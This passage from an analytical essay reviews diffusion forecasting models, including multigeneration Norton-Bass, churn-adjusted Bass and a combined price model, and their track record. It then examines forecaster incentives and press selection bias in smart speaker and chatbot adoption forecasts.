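The generalised model also requires forecasts of every future price and advertising budget. A company can use its own plans, but an outside analyst has to guess, and neither can be sure what competitors will charge.

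### Successive generations of a product

The Norton-Bass model is for products that come in generations, such as memory chips. Each new generation attracts new buyers and also takes buyers from older ones. For three generations, the sales rates are

- S₁ = F(t₁)b₁(1 − F(t₂))
- S₂ = F(t₂)(b₂ + F(t₁)b₁)(1 − F(t₃))
- S₃ = F(t₃)(b₃ + F(t₂)(b₂ + F(t₁)b₁))

Here tᵢ is the time since generation i went on sale, and F is zero before that date. Langrené and colleagues explain that bᵢ is the number of additional buyers generation i eventually reaches, multiplied by how often they buy.

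Suppose b₁ is 40 million units a year and b₂ is 20 million. The older generation has reached 90% of its potential and the newer one 30%, and there is no third generation yet. The older generation then sells 40 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 25.2 million units a year, and the newer one sells 0.3 × (20 + 36) = 16.8 million. Total sales are 42 million, compared with 36 million without the newer generation.

Adding the first two equations, with F(t₃) = 0, gives

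S₁ + S₂ = F(t₁)b₁ + F(t₂)b₂

People who switch from one generation to the other don't change total sales. The newer generation increases total sales only through b₂, which depends on how many new people it attracts and how often they buy. Nobody can observe b₂ before launch, so a forecaster who wants to know whether better voice AI will revive smart speakers has to assume a value for the most important number.

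There is some evidence from data not used to fit the models. In *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, Norton and Bass (1987) estimated the parameters from part of their data and projected shipments for later periods. In *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion*, Jiang and Jain distinguish people who skip a generation from those who upgrade after buying the older one. Their model has the same parameters as the Norton–Bass model, and overall it fit the data better and gave better forecasts.

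*A Population-Growth Model for Multiple Generations of Technology Products* compares its own model with the Bass and Norton-Bass models, using Intel's sales of high-end desktop processors. Its model was better suited to forecasts many months or years ahead. The model rates each product's strength, and its forecasts were more accurate when the ratings used performance alone rather than performance for the price. A forecaster would need to know how strong future processors will be and when they will go on sale. Intel may know this a few years ahead, but a forecaster of chatbots would need the same information about versions that don't exist yet.

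### People who stop using a service

Libai, Muller and Peres (2009) adapted the Bass model for services, which people can stop using. If N is the number of current users and δ the share who leave each year, then

dN/dt = (p + q(1 − δ)N/m)(m − N) − δN

People who leave can return, so they rejoin the pool of possible users. They also stop recommending the service, so the model multiplies q by 1 − δ. With the average p and q, use levels off at 74% of m if 10% leave each year and at 46% if 20% do. The simpler model of people who leave, in which leaving doesn't weaken imitation, gave 76% and 54%.

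Libai and colleagues applied the model to mobile phones, cable television and online banking in the United States. Ignoring people who left led to underestimating m by 30% on average and q by 39%, and overestimating p by 46%. In this model, m is the number of people who could ever use the service, so underestimating it is not the same as underestimating future use.

The extension corrects these parameters, but it doesn't change a forecast of current users made from the same data. Multiplying out the equation gives

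dN/dt = pm + (q(1 − δ) − p − δ)N − (q(1 − δ)/m)N²

The ordinary Bass model also has a constant, a term in N and a term in N², so fitting either equation to user counts gives the same curve and forecast. The fit determines only three coefficients, but the extended model has four unknowns, so the forecaster has to get δ from another source. Libai and colleagues used industry figures of 8% a year for mobile phones and about 16% for the other two services.

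Knowing δ is useful if δ is likely to change, or if the forecaster has data on how many people have ever tried a service and wants to predict how many still use it. The forecaster then has to predict δ for each future year. Libai and colleagues compared their valuations of seven companies with stock market values, but did not test their model on later user numbers.

### A combined model and simpler rivals

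Shi, Bigdeli and Li (2015), in *An examination of NPD models in the context of business models*, tested a model that can include prices, several versions of a product and people who leave. For each version of the product, the change in users over a period is

(p + Σ qⱼYⱼ/mⱼ) · (1 + β · ΔP/P) · (m − Y) − γY

Y is the number of users the version has at the start of the period, ΔP/P is the relative change in its price, and γ is the share of users who leave. The sum covers all versions, so users of a free version can influence people considering the paid one.

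The combined model was tested on British radio and television licences, an instant messaging service and a mobile phone network. In each case, the last one, two or three data points were held back and forecast. Most average errors were under 20%, but the forecast of total mobile subscriptions one period ahead missed by 39%. The combined model did better than the ordinary Bass model, especially further ahead, and was the only method to predict the turning point in mobile subscriptions.

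The third method compared was a standard statistics program that chooses a time-series formula automatically. It does not model adoption, but its forecasts were more reliable than those of either Bass-type model for the licences, where the data were smooth.

These results are encouraging but come from only three cases. Shi and colleagues also decided which influences to include after studying each case, and preferred the version of their model that fitted the complete data better. A forecaster working before the held-back years would not have had that information.

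Meade and Islam (2001) reviewed the wider literature in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* and concluded that simpler diffusion models tend to forecast better than complex ones. They also found it hard to beat forecasts that use a fixed adoption ceiling estimated from the data and no future values of inputs such as prices. Such ceilings can still be inaccurate, but the alternatives often add errors of their own.

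### Forecasters' incentives

Many forecasters could gain from predicting rapid growth. Research firms sell reports on the markets they forecast, and an investment firm such as Loup may benefit from enthusiasm about technology companies. These incentives could explain why so many smart speaker forecasts were too high.

The direction of the errors only weakly supports this idea. Gartner also sells research, but its 2016 forecast of smart speaker spending was far too low, and its revised forecast for 2021 was still less than a third of what Omdia counted for 2020. EMARKETER's forecasts of American chatbot use were also mostly too low.

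Forecasters also revised their predictions both up and down. In 2018 eMarketer raised its smart speaker forecast because adoption was stronger than expected (Enberg, 2018, *Hey Alexa, Who's Using Smart Speakers?*), and in 2020 it cut its forecast slightly. Loup had predicted sales of 7 million Apple HomePods in 2018, then estimated actual sales at 2.5 million and expected no more than 6 million even in 2025. These revisions look more like responses to recent sales than a constant effort to impress customers.

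But a firm could follow the data closely in the short run and still exaggerate its long-range forecasts, which nobody will check for years. Loup's forecast for 2019 was close, but its forecast for 2025 was about twice the outcome. Either exaggeration or an honest mistake about the ceiling could explain this. A better test would compare forecasts of the same quantity from firms that gain from high forecasts and firms that don't.

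### Which forecasts the press repeated

The press may have made forecasts look worse by repeating the most striking ones. Fortune's (2018) headline featured Adobe's prediction that nearly half of households would own a smart speaker, although Adobe had measured ownership at only 32%. *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* also leads with the forecast, but warns that OC&C's share of owners who shopped by voice was considerably higher than other results. Later lists can drop such warnings. 16Best's smart speaker statistics include a forecast that the market will exceed $19 billion in 2027.

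At least one less dramatic forecast was fairly accurate. Enberg expected 76.5 million Americans to use a smart speaker in 2020, which was 8% below eMarketer's own later estimate of 83.1 million. This is only one case, but it suggests that the best-known forecasts may not be representative.

Selection could have a large effect even if every forecaster were unbiased. Suppose five firms make independent forecasts, each as likely to be too high as too low, and half of all forecasts miss by more than a factor of 1.5. If the press repeats only the highest of the five, readers will typically see a forecast about twice the outcome. With ten firms, the typical ratio rises to about 2.5. (These figures assume that the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution.)

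A factor of two is close to Loup's error, but selection can't explain all the forecast errors. The smart speaker forecasters' errors were not independent, which makes the highest forecast less extreme compared with the rest. The press also reported more moderate forecasts, such as Parks's 47%, and most of these were too high. Measuring the effect of selection properly would require a list of every forecast published in a given year, including those in reports for paying clients, and the number of articles that repeated each one.
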